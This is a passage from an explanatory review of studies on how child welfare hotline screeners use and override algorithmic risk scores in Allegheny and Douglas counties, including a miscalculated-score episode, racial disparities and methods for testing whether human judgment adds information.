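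The analyst pairs cases with the same, or nearly the same, recorded details. She counts the errors in the real decisions, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two decisions, and counts again. She repeats the shuffling perhaps a thousand times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, she can reject the hypothesis that decisions and outcomes are independent given the recorded details. Only a few pairs affect the result, because a swap changes nothing when both cases received the same decision or had the same outcome.

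Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had a standard risk score calculated from nine characteristics, including blood pressure and pulse. They admitted 86 percent of the patients, although only about 42 percent turned out to need it. Their decisions were right 55 percent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and caught almost as many of the serious cases. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. The doctors evidently knew something that the nine characteristics didn't include. For instance, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which matters a good deal.

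The hospital data suited the test well because they gave the researchers a reasonable outcome for both admitted patients and those sent home. A different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the data showed whether patients sent home had to come back. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, that the paired cases are similar enough, and that the decision maker is trying to be accurate. Alur and colleagues list the first and last of these assumptions among the limits of their approach.

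Pairing families is difficult at a hotline because few match on all of the more than one hundred recorded items. The method also allows the analyst to match on the score, but two families that both score 19 may have very different histories. A screener who read the file well would then pass the test even if they heard nothing useful in the call.

A more serious problem is that the decision affects the outcome. In the example with random overrides, the outcome could be recorded removals, with 1,000 pairs in which the screener investigated one family and screened out the other. The removal rate is 20 percent for investigated families and 10 percent for screened-out families. In about 180 pairs, only the investigated family has a removal, so a swap would add errors. In about 80 pairs, only the screened-out family has one, so a swap would reduce errors. The test would therefore show strong evidence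 of expertise even though the screener's overrides were random.

### When the decision changes the outcome

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to decisions meant to change the outcome. It studied advisers at Georgia State University, who received an algorithm's warnings about at-risk students and also met the students in person. One student told an adviser about a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser put together a timetable with classrooms close to each other, which the adviser would not have known to do from administrative records.

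The researchers count an action as expertly targeted if it improves the outcome, if the adviser chose it because of information unavailable to the algorithm, and if it works better because of the circumstances that information revealed. For Daniel, an investigation would have to help him, the screener would have to order it because of something like his mother's incoherence on the phone, and it would have to do more good than it would in a family with the same records but a coherent mother.

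They prove that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes can establish by itself whether an override carries information, because different causes can produce identical data. If investigated children have more recorded removals, the screener may have heard signs of danger in the calls, or the investigations may have uncovered grounds for removal that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A link between decisions and outcomes among similar cases shows only that the decisions affect some people's outcomes, that the decision maker uses outside information, or both.

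Finding no link would be more informative, because expert targeting should normally produce one unless two effects cancel exactly. Schechtman and colleagues consider such cancellation rare, and it probably is, though the screeners who misread the calls in the table above show how it could happen. Both groups there have a removal rate of 16 percent, even though the calls influenced the decisions and the decisions influenced the records.

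At Georgia State, five of the advisers' types of intervention showed the link, so the researchers estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly expert. They then read the advisers' notes for signs of the reasons for their decisions, and found references to personal circumstances, career goals and money troubles. Screeners' written reasons could serve the same purpose in child welfare. Notes can show that a screener considered something outside the model's data, which the numbers alone can't, but outcomes are also needed to judge whether what she considered was a good guide to danger.

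A theoretical result in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) is even less encouraging about relying on outcomes. In its setup, a decision maker and an adviser each have some information, and an observer sees the result only of the option chosen. If both make the best choice they can, the observer can't determine from the data whether following the adviser would have been better. She can sometimes identify the better-informed of the two if both act strategically to win her test, which a fixed statistical model doesn't do.

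Babichenko also finds that such a test can worsen the decisions it is meant to evaluate. With two options, no test that averages the scores of individual decisions can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the achievable benefit. Choosing at random would already provide half. The model is abstract, but a similar incentive could arise at a hotline. If a county graded screeners by how few removals followed their overrides, screeners could improve their grades by screening out the families that nobody was likely to report again.

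## Allegheny County: screeners facing miscalculated scores

The technical fault in Allegheny's scores lasted well beyond the tool's first year. When the AFST queried the county's databases, some queries returned a zero where the record held a count or a "yes", so a mother with four earlier referrals could enter the model as a mother with none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault continued until February 2019 and that screeners didn't know about it. (A separate problem, which the county fixed after four months, gave newborns a score of 0.)

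The fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how screeners respond to wrong scores, because no county would deliberately show its screeners false scores about real children. If the fault had dropped the earlier referrals in Daniel's case and the screen had shown a 9 instead of a 16, a screener who relied on the score would have been less likely to send anyone to the house.

### How wrong the scores were

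*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score shown to screeners for each referral with the score the model later produced from corrected inputs. Even with correct inputs, the model could still be wrong about the family. The study covered 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. It excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice to make in those cases.

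The same three researchers reanalyzed the data with regression models in Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), a paper with almost the same title. Their sample of 10,946 referrals from the same months breaks down as follows.

| Score on screen | Referrals | Share | Default missing when it should have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% | 1,682 |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% | 223 |
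| Too high | 2,652 | 24% | 53 |

Fewer than a quarter of the scores were exactly right, but only 10 percent of cases were off by more than 5 points. A missing count usually lowers a score, but it can raise one if the model treats that item as a sign of lower risk.

The fault affected the default more severely. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have triggered it, 1,958 (69 percent) appeared without it. This could happen even when the score on screen was correct, because the screen showed the higher of two models' scores, while the default depended only on the removal model. Only 41 referrals carried a default they should not have had.

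### Which score the decisions followed

Screeners did not rely only on the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. Had they relied only on the displayed score, they would have screened in the same share of referrals with the same score, whether it was right or wrong. Across the whole scale, decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one, although no screener had seen the correct score.

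Screeners reacted much less to scores that were too high. They screened in fewer of the overrated families only at the top of the scale. When a default appeared by mistake, they screened in 57 percent of referrals, compared with 66 percent of all referrals with a default. If the 2020 sample had about as many mistaken defaults as the later one, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues instead compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the individual screener and the types of allegation. The odds of screening in were about 70 percent higher for families whose shown score was too low than for families whose shown score was correct, although screeners who followed the shown score would have investigated fewer of the families with low scores. If screeners would have screened in half of a group with correct scores, they would have screened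 in about 63 percent of an otherwise similar group with scores that were too low, and about 54 percent of one with scores that were too high.

The 63 percent is odd because a screener who ignored the score and read every file perfectly would have no reason to treat two families with the same correct score differently. The underrated families must have differed in some other way. They were probably more likely to have something on record, since a query that wrongly returns zero does no harm when the true count is zero. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other data about the case, which confirms that it wasn't random, but neither they nor the county could reproduce it.

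This limits what the comparison can show. If the underrated families really were in more danger, screeners might have investigated even more of them had they seen the right score. The researchers accept that their analysis can rule out blind obedience to the score but can't measure how much wrong scores misled screeners. The errors do seem to have had some effect. Other things being equal, the odds of screening in were about 20 percent lower when a default that should have appeared was missing, and more than twice as high when one appeared by mistake. The latter result was based on 41 referrals and did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

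The recalculated score also has a weakness, because details such as who counts as the alleged perpetrator could change between the call and the recalculation. If investigators supplied some of those changes, the recalculated score would have risen mainly for families already screened in, and screeners would seem to have spotted an error that didn't exist when they decided. Fogliato and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores, and the zeros were certainly the larger problem.

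Screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates in interviews that they understood the tool well but had mixed confidence in its scores. Their decisions still changed when it arrived, which is evidence against another possibility, that they paid so little attention to the tool that its errors hardly mattered. Among referrals whose correct score qualified for the default, they screened in 65 percent before the launch and 77 percent afterwards, while the rate for all other referrals fell from 61 to 49 percent. The 77 percent rate was about the same whether or not the default appeared on screen. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of these referrals still had fairly high scores on screen, and suggest that the tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

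### Experience made little difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners coped with the fault partly because many had learned the job before the score existed and knew how to read the raw records. They asked whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 seniors had handled at least 300 referrals before the score's launch and at least 300 after. The 16 juniors had started after the launch and handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary staff, who handled a quarter of the referrals.

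Among 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, juniors screened in a smaller share than seniors did at the same score, after adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. The regression results imply a gap of nearly 10 percentage points at a score of 1, about 6 points at 13 and 4 points at 20. The gap narrows because juniors' decisions followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in juniors' screen-in rate and 0.8 in seniors'.

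Senior screeners may be more cautious, or they may have received more serious calls. The three groups' referrals had almost identical average scores, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave experienced staff the more complex cases, and that complexity might not affect the score.

To see how each group dealt with the fault, Cheng and Chouldechova used the 14,475 referrals up to July 2018 for which they had both scores. Where no default appeared on screen, they compared referrals with the same shown score and similar recorded details. A score that was too low went with a higher screen-in rate by these amounts:

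- **Seniors:** 13.8 percentage points
- **Juniors:** 14.8 points
- **Temporary staff:** 14.0 points

These estimates are practically the same, though they are imprecise enough that a true difference of four or five points between seniors and juniors would still fit the data. They don't support the idea that only people trained without the score could work around its errors. None of the groups clearly adjusted for scores that were too high.

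When a default appeared, supervisors seemed somewhat more willing to dismiss referrals with scores that were too high if they came from senior screeners, perhaps because senior screeners argued the case better. With fewer than 1,500 such referrals, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest two reasons why screeners dealt with low scores better than high ones. Staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, or they may find it harder to recognise a score that is too high. Both could plausibly be true. A screener who sees a score of 6 for a family with three old referrals has a concrete reason to doubt it, but one who sees a 17 for a family with a thin file may assume that the model used information she hasn't found.

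The fault also distorted comparisons by race. Scores for Black children were more often too low, and scores for white children more often too high. When the displayed scores were the same, screeners screened in referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. The gap shrank to 0.2 points once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for which scores were wrong. An auditor with only the displayed scores could have concluded that screeners were treating equally risky families differently.

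In Fogliato and colleagues' sample, screeners using the tool screened in 62 percent of referrals involving Black children and 53 percent of other referrals. If the county had investigated the same number of referrals strictly in order of the displayed score, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent. Screeners' use of other information therefore narrowed the gap. This doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, and the simulation used the faulty scores.

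### Correcting the model's inputs or adding to them

If Daniel's screen shows a 9, his screener might open the child welfare case system, see the four earlier referrals and screen him in. Those referrals are a good reason to override the score, but they were already in the county's databases, and a repaired query would have included them in the score. She might instead screen him in because of how his mother sounded on the phone, which no repaired query could have captured. Either decision would count as a successful override, but only information from the call gives a reason to expect screeners to improve on a model that works properly.

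Much of the evidence from the fault suggests that screeners were correcting the inputs. Version 1 of the model contained nothing about the allegation, so when the correct score was higher than the one on screen, the difference came mostly from the family's recorded history. Screeners could look up that history, and De-Arteaga and colleagues name this access as a key reason for the result. Screeners also had some time to do so, since a referral took 25 to 35 minutes on average, from taking the call to finishing the report.

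Screeners had also been using this kind of information before they had a score. In the 19 months before the launch, their screen-in rate already rose with the score the model would have given, most steeply at the low end. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at seven screeners who had handled at least 500 referrals in each period. Three screeners' decisions had tracked the family's history especially closely before the launch, and seeing the score did little to strengthen that link.

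Screening decisions followed the displayed score more closely after the repair. While the fault lasted, each extra point in the score was associated with a 0.6 percentage point rise in the screen-in rate, after adjusting for the details of the referral. From February to December 2019, the rise was 1.9 points. This could be because screeners were reading the files for themselves, and their own view agreed with the score more often once it was right. But the county had replaced the whole model two months before the repair, and the new version included allegation types, so the larger rise could have other causes.

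The call probably played a part as well. Calls about families with more on record may also be more alarming. If so, a screener who never opened the file would still seem to be correcting the score. When Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted only for the shown score, referrals whose score was too low had a screen-in rate 27 percentage points higher. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor cut this to 16 points, and adding the recorded details of the referral, including the allegations, cut it to 12. The remaining 12 points could come from the family's history, which the adjustment mostly left out, or from unrecorded things the caller said.

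Among families with the same correct score, screeners were more likely to investigate those whose displayed scores were too low. Something beyond the correct score caused this gap, but even this comparison doesn't show whether it was the call or the family's file. It could be the file, because two families with the same score can have very different histories, and a screener may give a long history more weight than the model does.

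Allegheny may already have data that could distinguish between the two explanations. Not every screener routinely searched beyond the child welfare system, so if screeners were correcting the score from the files, they should have done so more often when the missing item was an earlier child welfare referral than when it was a jail record. If they were relying on the call instead, it should make little difference which system held the missing item. Logs of which records each screener opened would make this test much more precise.

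Screeners rate risk and safety before they see the score, so these ratings could help show whether a screener's concern came before or after she saw the score. A high rating on a referral whose score was wrongly low would mean that she was already worried. If she gave a low rating but still screened the referral in, that would suggest she thought the score looked wrong and went back to the file. None of the three papers uses the ratings in this way.

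An experiment with invented referrals could test this more directly. Researchers could give screeners scores that are too low and vary whether they also receive the file, a recording of the call, or both. If screeners who had only the call did no better than chance at spotting the low scores, the correction would have to come from the file. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when no real child is involved.

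### What happened to the children

The findings above concern what screeners knew, and their decisions could still have been poor. The only outcomes in these studies are what investigators did next. Among screened-in referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This is fairly good evidence that screeners were not choosing these families indiscriminately, because screening in a larger share of a group would normally bring in more families who don't need help.

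Fogliato and colleagues found a similar result among families with the same correct score, but their measure is skewed towards families who have had a case before. It counts an investigation as justified if the agency opened a case for services or reopened a closed one, and only families with an earlier case can have one reopened. A long record could also have influenced both the screener and the investigator, even if the child was in no greater danger.

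The outcome data don't include the families that screeners dismissed, as expected given the selective labels problem. In that same range of scores, screeners screened out at least four in ten of the underrated referrals. A wrong score was most likely to have harmed the children in these referrals, but the studies don't report whether anyone later hurt them, or even whether anyone called about them again. Cheng and Chouldechova say that, without good data on maltreatment, they can describe patterns in decisions but not the quality of those decisions.

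It is also easier for screeners to improve on a miscalculated score than on a correct one. Testing whether they improve on a working model would require a comparison like the one Angelova and colleagues made for bail judges, which depended on near-random assignment of cases. Allegheny's supervisors sometimes chose who got the difficult calls, so assignment there was not always close to random.

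## Allegheny County: reasons screeners give and the results of their overrides

The studies of the fault used records of past decisions, so researchers could only infer why a screener had gone against a score. In July 2021 a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh visited the screening office to watch the work and ask screeners about their reasons. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The researchers followed 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation made with a score, and watched two supervisors make another 14 decisions. The sample of 21 decisions is small, but the staff thought aloud as they made them, which gave the researchers evidence of their reasoning that administrative records lack.

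### What screeners say the score leaves out

Screeners and supervisors said they override the score mainly because of the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which someone makes it. The AFST has data only on the broad type of allegation.

The caller's motive was one such circumstance. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and screeners call these "retaliation reports". Each report adds to the family's referral history, which tends to raise the score even if nothing has changed for the child. Screeners also discounted some repeated calls as cultural misunderstandings. If the report about Daniel had come from his father during a custody case, the family's records would be the same, but the screener would have more reason to check the story before acting on it.

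Screeners also knew who was actually around the child. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the referral included the father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The staff found no other sign of immediate danger and screened the family out. In another, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a visiting relative. The model had no information about the visit, and the staff screened the family in.

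In both cases the screener had information that the model lacked. Other reasons were about records the model may already have used. One screener dismissed a parent's criminal history because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life. The model may not have had data on the new life, but it probably had the age of the record. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the same visits, reports that six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with long histories in public systems and underestimated it for families without them. (This is a different Cheng from the one who studied the fault with Chouldechova.) They may be right, but their complaint is about how the model weighs the records.

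Sometimes the screener was judging something other than what the model predicts, which is whether the child will be removed from home within two years. One referral scored 20, but the screener wanted to screen it out because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. A supervisor complained of high scores for fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds reported only for missing school. In both cases, the score could still be a good forecast of removal. Staff distinguished between safety, meaning danger now, and risk, meaning harm later. Some told Kawakami and colleagues that they shouldn't base screening decisions on a two-year forecast. Others were willing to consider one but didn't know how to combine it with their judgment of immediate danger.

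Workload came into it too. One supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13, reasoning that investigators already had enough to do.

A screener could have several of these reasons for a single decision. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report that a mother of four was using drugs and neglecting her children. The score was 11, which she considered low. She recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the children's young ages, an earlier truancy report and the bad teeth some of the children had, and said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough. The model had the children's ages and the truancy report, and could have had the drug allegation as a yes-or-no flag. It had no information about the children's teeth, but the screener's disagreement with the model came mostly from weighing the items differently.

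### Guessing what is in the score

A screener has to know what a score includes in order to correct for what it leaves out. Allegheny published the model's documentation online but deliberately told its own staff little about the model, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most of the people Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about which records the model used, and one screener asked the interviewer which ones they were.

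Screeners formed their own beliefs about how the tool scored families. They would look through a family's records and guess the score before running the tool, and they discussed surprising scores with each other. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative on the referral to see how much that person's records mattered. Kawakami and colleagues compared the screeners' beliefs with the published documentation for version 2.

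| What staff believed raises the score | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals | Correct |
| More contact with public services | Partly correct: substance abuse records raise it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly, and benefit records no longer count |
| More people on the referral | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it |
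| Younger alleged victims | Largely correct |

These are good guesses for people who had only the scores to go on. The mistakes still matter, because they can turn real information into a worse decision. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a referral, ran the tool again and saw the score go up. A screener with that belief who hears about drug use will count it twice, since the score already reflects the allegation and she then adds her own adjustment. The opposite mistake is also possible. One supervisor believed that receiving public assistance drove scores up, years after the county had taken benefit records out of the model. If he marks down a high score for a poor family on those grounds, he is correcting for something that isn't there. (Other records that are more common among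 poor families could still raise their scores.)

Screeners' beliefs about the model also affected the data they entered. One screener, who knew that allegation types affected the score, avoided entering too many if they might raise it unfairly. The supervisor would then see a lower score without knowing that the screener's opinion had helped lower it.

Some staff admitted to going along with the default to screen in against their own judgement. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode it, and several people believed there was an unspoken limit. Staff who had questioned a score in the required written explanations said the replies mostly explained why the score was right. This pressure probably leads screeners to save their overrides for the cases they feel surest about. A study that counts only overrides would miss weaker disagreements, and the overrides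 it counts may be better informed than screeners' doubts in general.

### Screeners compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with those that a rule based only on the score would have produced. Under this rule, every child with a score of 15 or more would be screened in and the rest screened out. They chose 15 because the tool's display labelled scores of 15 or more as high risk, and because the share of children investigated would then be close to the actual share (62 percent, compared with 58 percent). They excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate.

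The researchers were mainly interested in race and measured the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in. They also calculated this gap for January 2015 to July 2016, before the county began using the tool.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners with no score | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The score alone (simulated) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
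| Screeners with a score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The rule's gap at a threshold of 15 is its second largest for thresholds from 10 to 20, but the screeners' gap was smaller than the rule's at all of those thresholds.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to screeners weighing the whole referral and adjusting for the model's faults, especially its heavy use of records from public systems, in which Black families appear more often. They may be right, but the smaller gap is weak evidence that screeners had information the model lacked, because deciding every case by coin toss would eliminate the gap.

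According to the paper's totals, screeners screened in about 67 percent of the children whom the rule would have screened in, and about 42 percent of the others. If they had picked children at random at those two rates, without regard to race, the gap would have been about 5 points. Random disagreement with the rule would therefore have narrowed the gap more than the screeners' actual decisions did.

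The paper also reports that screeners overrode the rule and screened out 22.3 percent of all referred Black children and 17.6 percent of all referred white children. But the rule would have screened in a much larger share of the Black children. Among the children it would have screened in, screeners screened out about 31 percent of the Black children and 35 percent of the white children, so they don't seem to have been more sceptical of high scores for Black families. The difference doesn't show that they were biased either, since Black children in the high-scoring group may have had higher scores within it, or more worrying calls.

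Screeners and the rule disagreed about just over a third of the children. Some of these disagreements were not overrides, even in the loose sense, because Cheng and colleagues used the recalculated scores to find out what decisions a properly working tool would have produced. A screener who saw a 9 because of the fault and dismissed the family would count as having rejected the recalculated score of 16.

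County officials objected to the comparison. Erin Dalton, the department's director, called it a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool, according to the Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The county also complained that the data were old, so the researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. Dalton is right that nobody in Allegheny proposed letting the score decide alone. But finding out what screeners add to a score requires a hypothetical comparison between their decisions and what would have happened without them.

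### Why the score came out as more accurate

Cheng and colleagues found that the score alone was more accurate than screeners who used it. They counted a decision to screen in as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone made a new report within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened.

This analysis measured screeners' decisions against nearly the same outcomes that the developers built version 1 of the AFST to predict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the interviews to argue that screeners had a different goal.

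The two best-informed kinds of override from the interviews show how much this matters. In the case of the low-scoring family with the visiting relative, an investigator might make sure that the relative leaves. If the child then stays at home and nobody calls again, the screener's decision counts as an error because there was no removal or new report. The score counts as correct, even though following it would have meant no investigation. In the other kind of override, a screener recognises a custody feud behind a high score and screens the family out. If the other parent phones with the same story a month later, the screener's decision is again counted as an error and the score as correct.

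Another problem in the first example, related to selective labels, is that an investigation can change the outcome. Cheng and colleagues could judge the rule only by what happened after the screeners' decisions. They suspect that screening a family out makes a removal less likely and a new report more likely, and they acknowledge that this may distort the rule's measured accuracy. It isn't obvious whether the net effect would be to overstate or understate it.

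Some of the screeners' overrides were surely mistakes, and saying that they had a different aim can excuse almost any poor record. But researchers could test this explanation. If screeners have extra information about the outcome the model predicts, the families they dismiss should have fewer removals over two years than other families with the same score would have had without an investigation. If they are instead good judges of present danger, the difference should appear mainly in the first days or weeks, perhaps in emergency visits or injuries, and could be gone after two years. If they are adding noise, there should be no difference over either period.

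The interviews don't show which of these possibilities explains the decisions in the data. They took place three years after the last of those decisions, when staff were using a later version of the tool, so nobody can match a reason to an override. The recorded meetings in Douglas County come closer to allowing this. The researchers had also shown the staff figures on the racial gap before asking what might explain it, which encourages people to find good reasons for a result they hadn't planned. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

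### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked how the score changed screeners' decisions, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked how screeners' decisions differed from those the score alone would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the racial gap in screening before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016, using 79,725 general protective services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Their method assumes that the gap would have stayed on the same path without the tool.

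Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent, once screeners had the score. Among referrals with the same score and similar recorded details, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

This second comparison bears more directly on what screeners know. Before the tool, screeners treated Black and white families differently because of something beyond the score and the recorded details. It might have been bias or useful information from the calls. If it was useful information, losing half of its effect should have made screening worse.

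Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign of that. They counted a referral as missed if screeners dismissed it and the child entered foster care within six months. Missed referrals fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals involving white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. Investigations not followed by a removal within six months also fell, by 4 percent for both groups. It is encouraging that both errors fell, because an agency can easily reduce one by accepting more of the other. However, both are measured as shares of all referrals, so an increase in milder calls that any screener would have dismissed could lower them even if screeners' decisions didn't improve. Changes in state law did bring in more calls during these years. The researchers could compare the trend in unnecessary investigations with abuse referrals, where the same measure rose.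 They had no such comparison for missed referrals, because the county never screens out an abuse referral.

Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the gap shrank by 6 points and stayed smaller. Across all referrals, it shrank sharply at first and then widened again somewhat. Most high-scoring referrals came with the default to screen in, which probably explains the lasting effect more than anything screeners learned from the score. In this group, missed referrals fell and investigations without a removal rose, which is roughly what would happen if the county simply investigated more of these families.

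Among referrals with low and medium scores, defaults played little part for most of the period, and investigations without a removal fell while missed referrals stayed about the same. Screeners apparently used the score to leave more families alone without overlooking more of the children whom a court would soon remove. This is the best evidence from Allegheny that screeners with a score choose better than screeners without one, though the doubt about milder calls applies here too.

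Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county, as the paper discloses. Estimates of the tool's effect on the racial gap in investigations have changed over time. In 2022 the Associated Press described an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no statistically significant effect. A draft of *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) put the overall reduction at 2.0 points, or 19 percent. The published version puts it at 3.3 points. It leaves out referrals after September 2019, sensibly, because the pandemic would have disrupted the follow-up. But since the overall effect was fading, dropping the last months may have made it look larger. The estimate for families with the same score has been steadier, at 2.7 points in the draft and 3.1 in the final paper.

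The two studies' figures are compatible, although one study could be read as crediting the screeners with a smaller gap and the other as crediting the tool. The published paper calls Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical", but their own data show the gap falling from 11.3 points before the tool to 9 points after it, a change of the same order as the one Rittenhouse and colleagues report. The gap under the score alone would have been 20 points, so screeners with a score had a smaller gap than either would have had alone.

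A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and complementarity requires screeners using the score to do better than either screeners or the score alone. A county deciding whether to buy a tool needs the comparison with its screeners before they had it, while a county that already has one and is deciding how freely to allow overrides needs the comparison with the score. On removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that screeners using the score did better than screeners alone, while Cheng and colleagues' figures show them to be less accurate than the score alone. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the score helped the screeners but their overrides, on balance, made its decisions worse. However, the two papers define errors differently and cover different periods, and only Cheng and colleagues count a second phone call as proof that the agency should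 have acted on the first.

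## Douglas County: recorded discussions of the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in which screeners in Douglas County, Colorado, made decisions about 207 referrals. The researchers taped 52 meetings, but 11 of the recordings didn't save properly. The transcripts include what a team said about a referral before and after it saw the score, so researchers can match reasons to decisions. In Allegheny, screeners explained their overrides in interviews three years after the last of the decisions that researchers had analysed.

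Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver with about 346,000 residents in 2018. It introduced its risk model, the Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA), in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid* by the Centre for Social Data Analytics. The Centre, a research group at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, built the model, drawing heavily on its earlier work for Allegheny. Recording began soon after the launch, when staff were still getting used to the score.

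Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see a score. Eiermann and colleagues don't say how many, but the precision of their statistics suggests roughly 60 to 100.

### What the team and the model had to go on

Colorado requires counties to screen most referrals in a group called a RED team ("read, evaluate, direct"). In Douglas County, two or three teams meet each morning to review the previous day's referrals. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that each team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and that the membership changes daily. About 15 percent of referrals bypass the teams, including those that need an immediate response, so the recorded discussions leave out many of the most urgent referrals.

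A team first looks up the family's records, then reads the current report, then discusses what to do. Teams in the trial's treatment group were told to open the score only after this first assessment. In a four-week pilot, the county had tried showing the score both before and after the assessment. Showing it first might have saved time, but some people worried that teams would see a high score and screen the family in without further thought.

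This order is useful for studying overrides because the team has already made a judgement when it sees the score. It probably also weakens the score's influence, since a team that wants to follow a surprising score has to reopen a decision it has just made.

Like version 2 of the AFST, the DCDA predicts removal within two years and shows the highest score of any child on the referral. The developers started with 460 predictors and again used LASSO, which discards some of them.

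| Information | Model | RED team |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare history | Yes (155 predictors, 5 of them on juvenile justice) | Yes |
| Public benefit records | Yes (218) | Not in the usual review |
| Ages and genders | Yes (51) | Yes |
| Active court and child welfare cases | Yes (10) | Yes |
| Who is listed on the current referral | Yes (26) | Yes |
| What the caller alleges | No | Yes |
| Parents' criminal records | No | Yes |

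In Douglas County, only the team would have had parents' criminal records, whereas in Allegheny a jail record could count towards the score. The Douglas County team therefore had information from a database that the model lacked, in addition to what it learned from the call.

Teams had little time to use the information available to them. Eiermann and colleagues found that referrals took about 12 minutes on average and ranged from 1 to 40 minutes. Teams spent about 3 minutes on the family's records, 4.5 on the current report and just under 3 on the initial deliberation. Three minutes may be enough for a family with no history, but one caseworker mentioned a referral with 29 "priors", the teams' word for earlier contact with child protection or the courts.

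### Welcoming, ignoring and explaining the score

When the score matched the team's view, the team noted this with some satisfaction and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched their own view.

Mid-range scores frustrated the teams, who had to choose between two options and wanted the score to indicate which one. One team was still unsure about a complex referral after discussing it, and thought the score of 8 reflected that uncertainty. A worker on another referral called a 12 "a very neutral number". A third dismissed mid-range scores as useless.

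These workers treated scores in the middle of the scale as if they meant medium risk. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of placement within two years, so placement was unlikely for a child with an 8. Those who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance. A 12 wasn't quite neutral either, because the developers had divided the scale using families from across the Denver area, who were typically at higher risk than those in Douglas County. A Douglas family with a 12 would therefore rank higher among local referrals than among those from the whole Denver area. The screen displayed the percentages next to the score, but the teams discussed only the score.

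There are still some reasons to ignore these scores. Eiermann and colleagues point out that predicted placement rates differ only moderately in the middle of the scale. Moving from an 8 to a 12 therefore should not change anyone's mind very much. A low chance of placement over two years also doesn't show whether a worrying but ambiguous call needs a visit this week.

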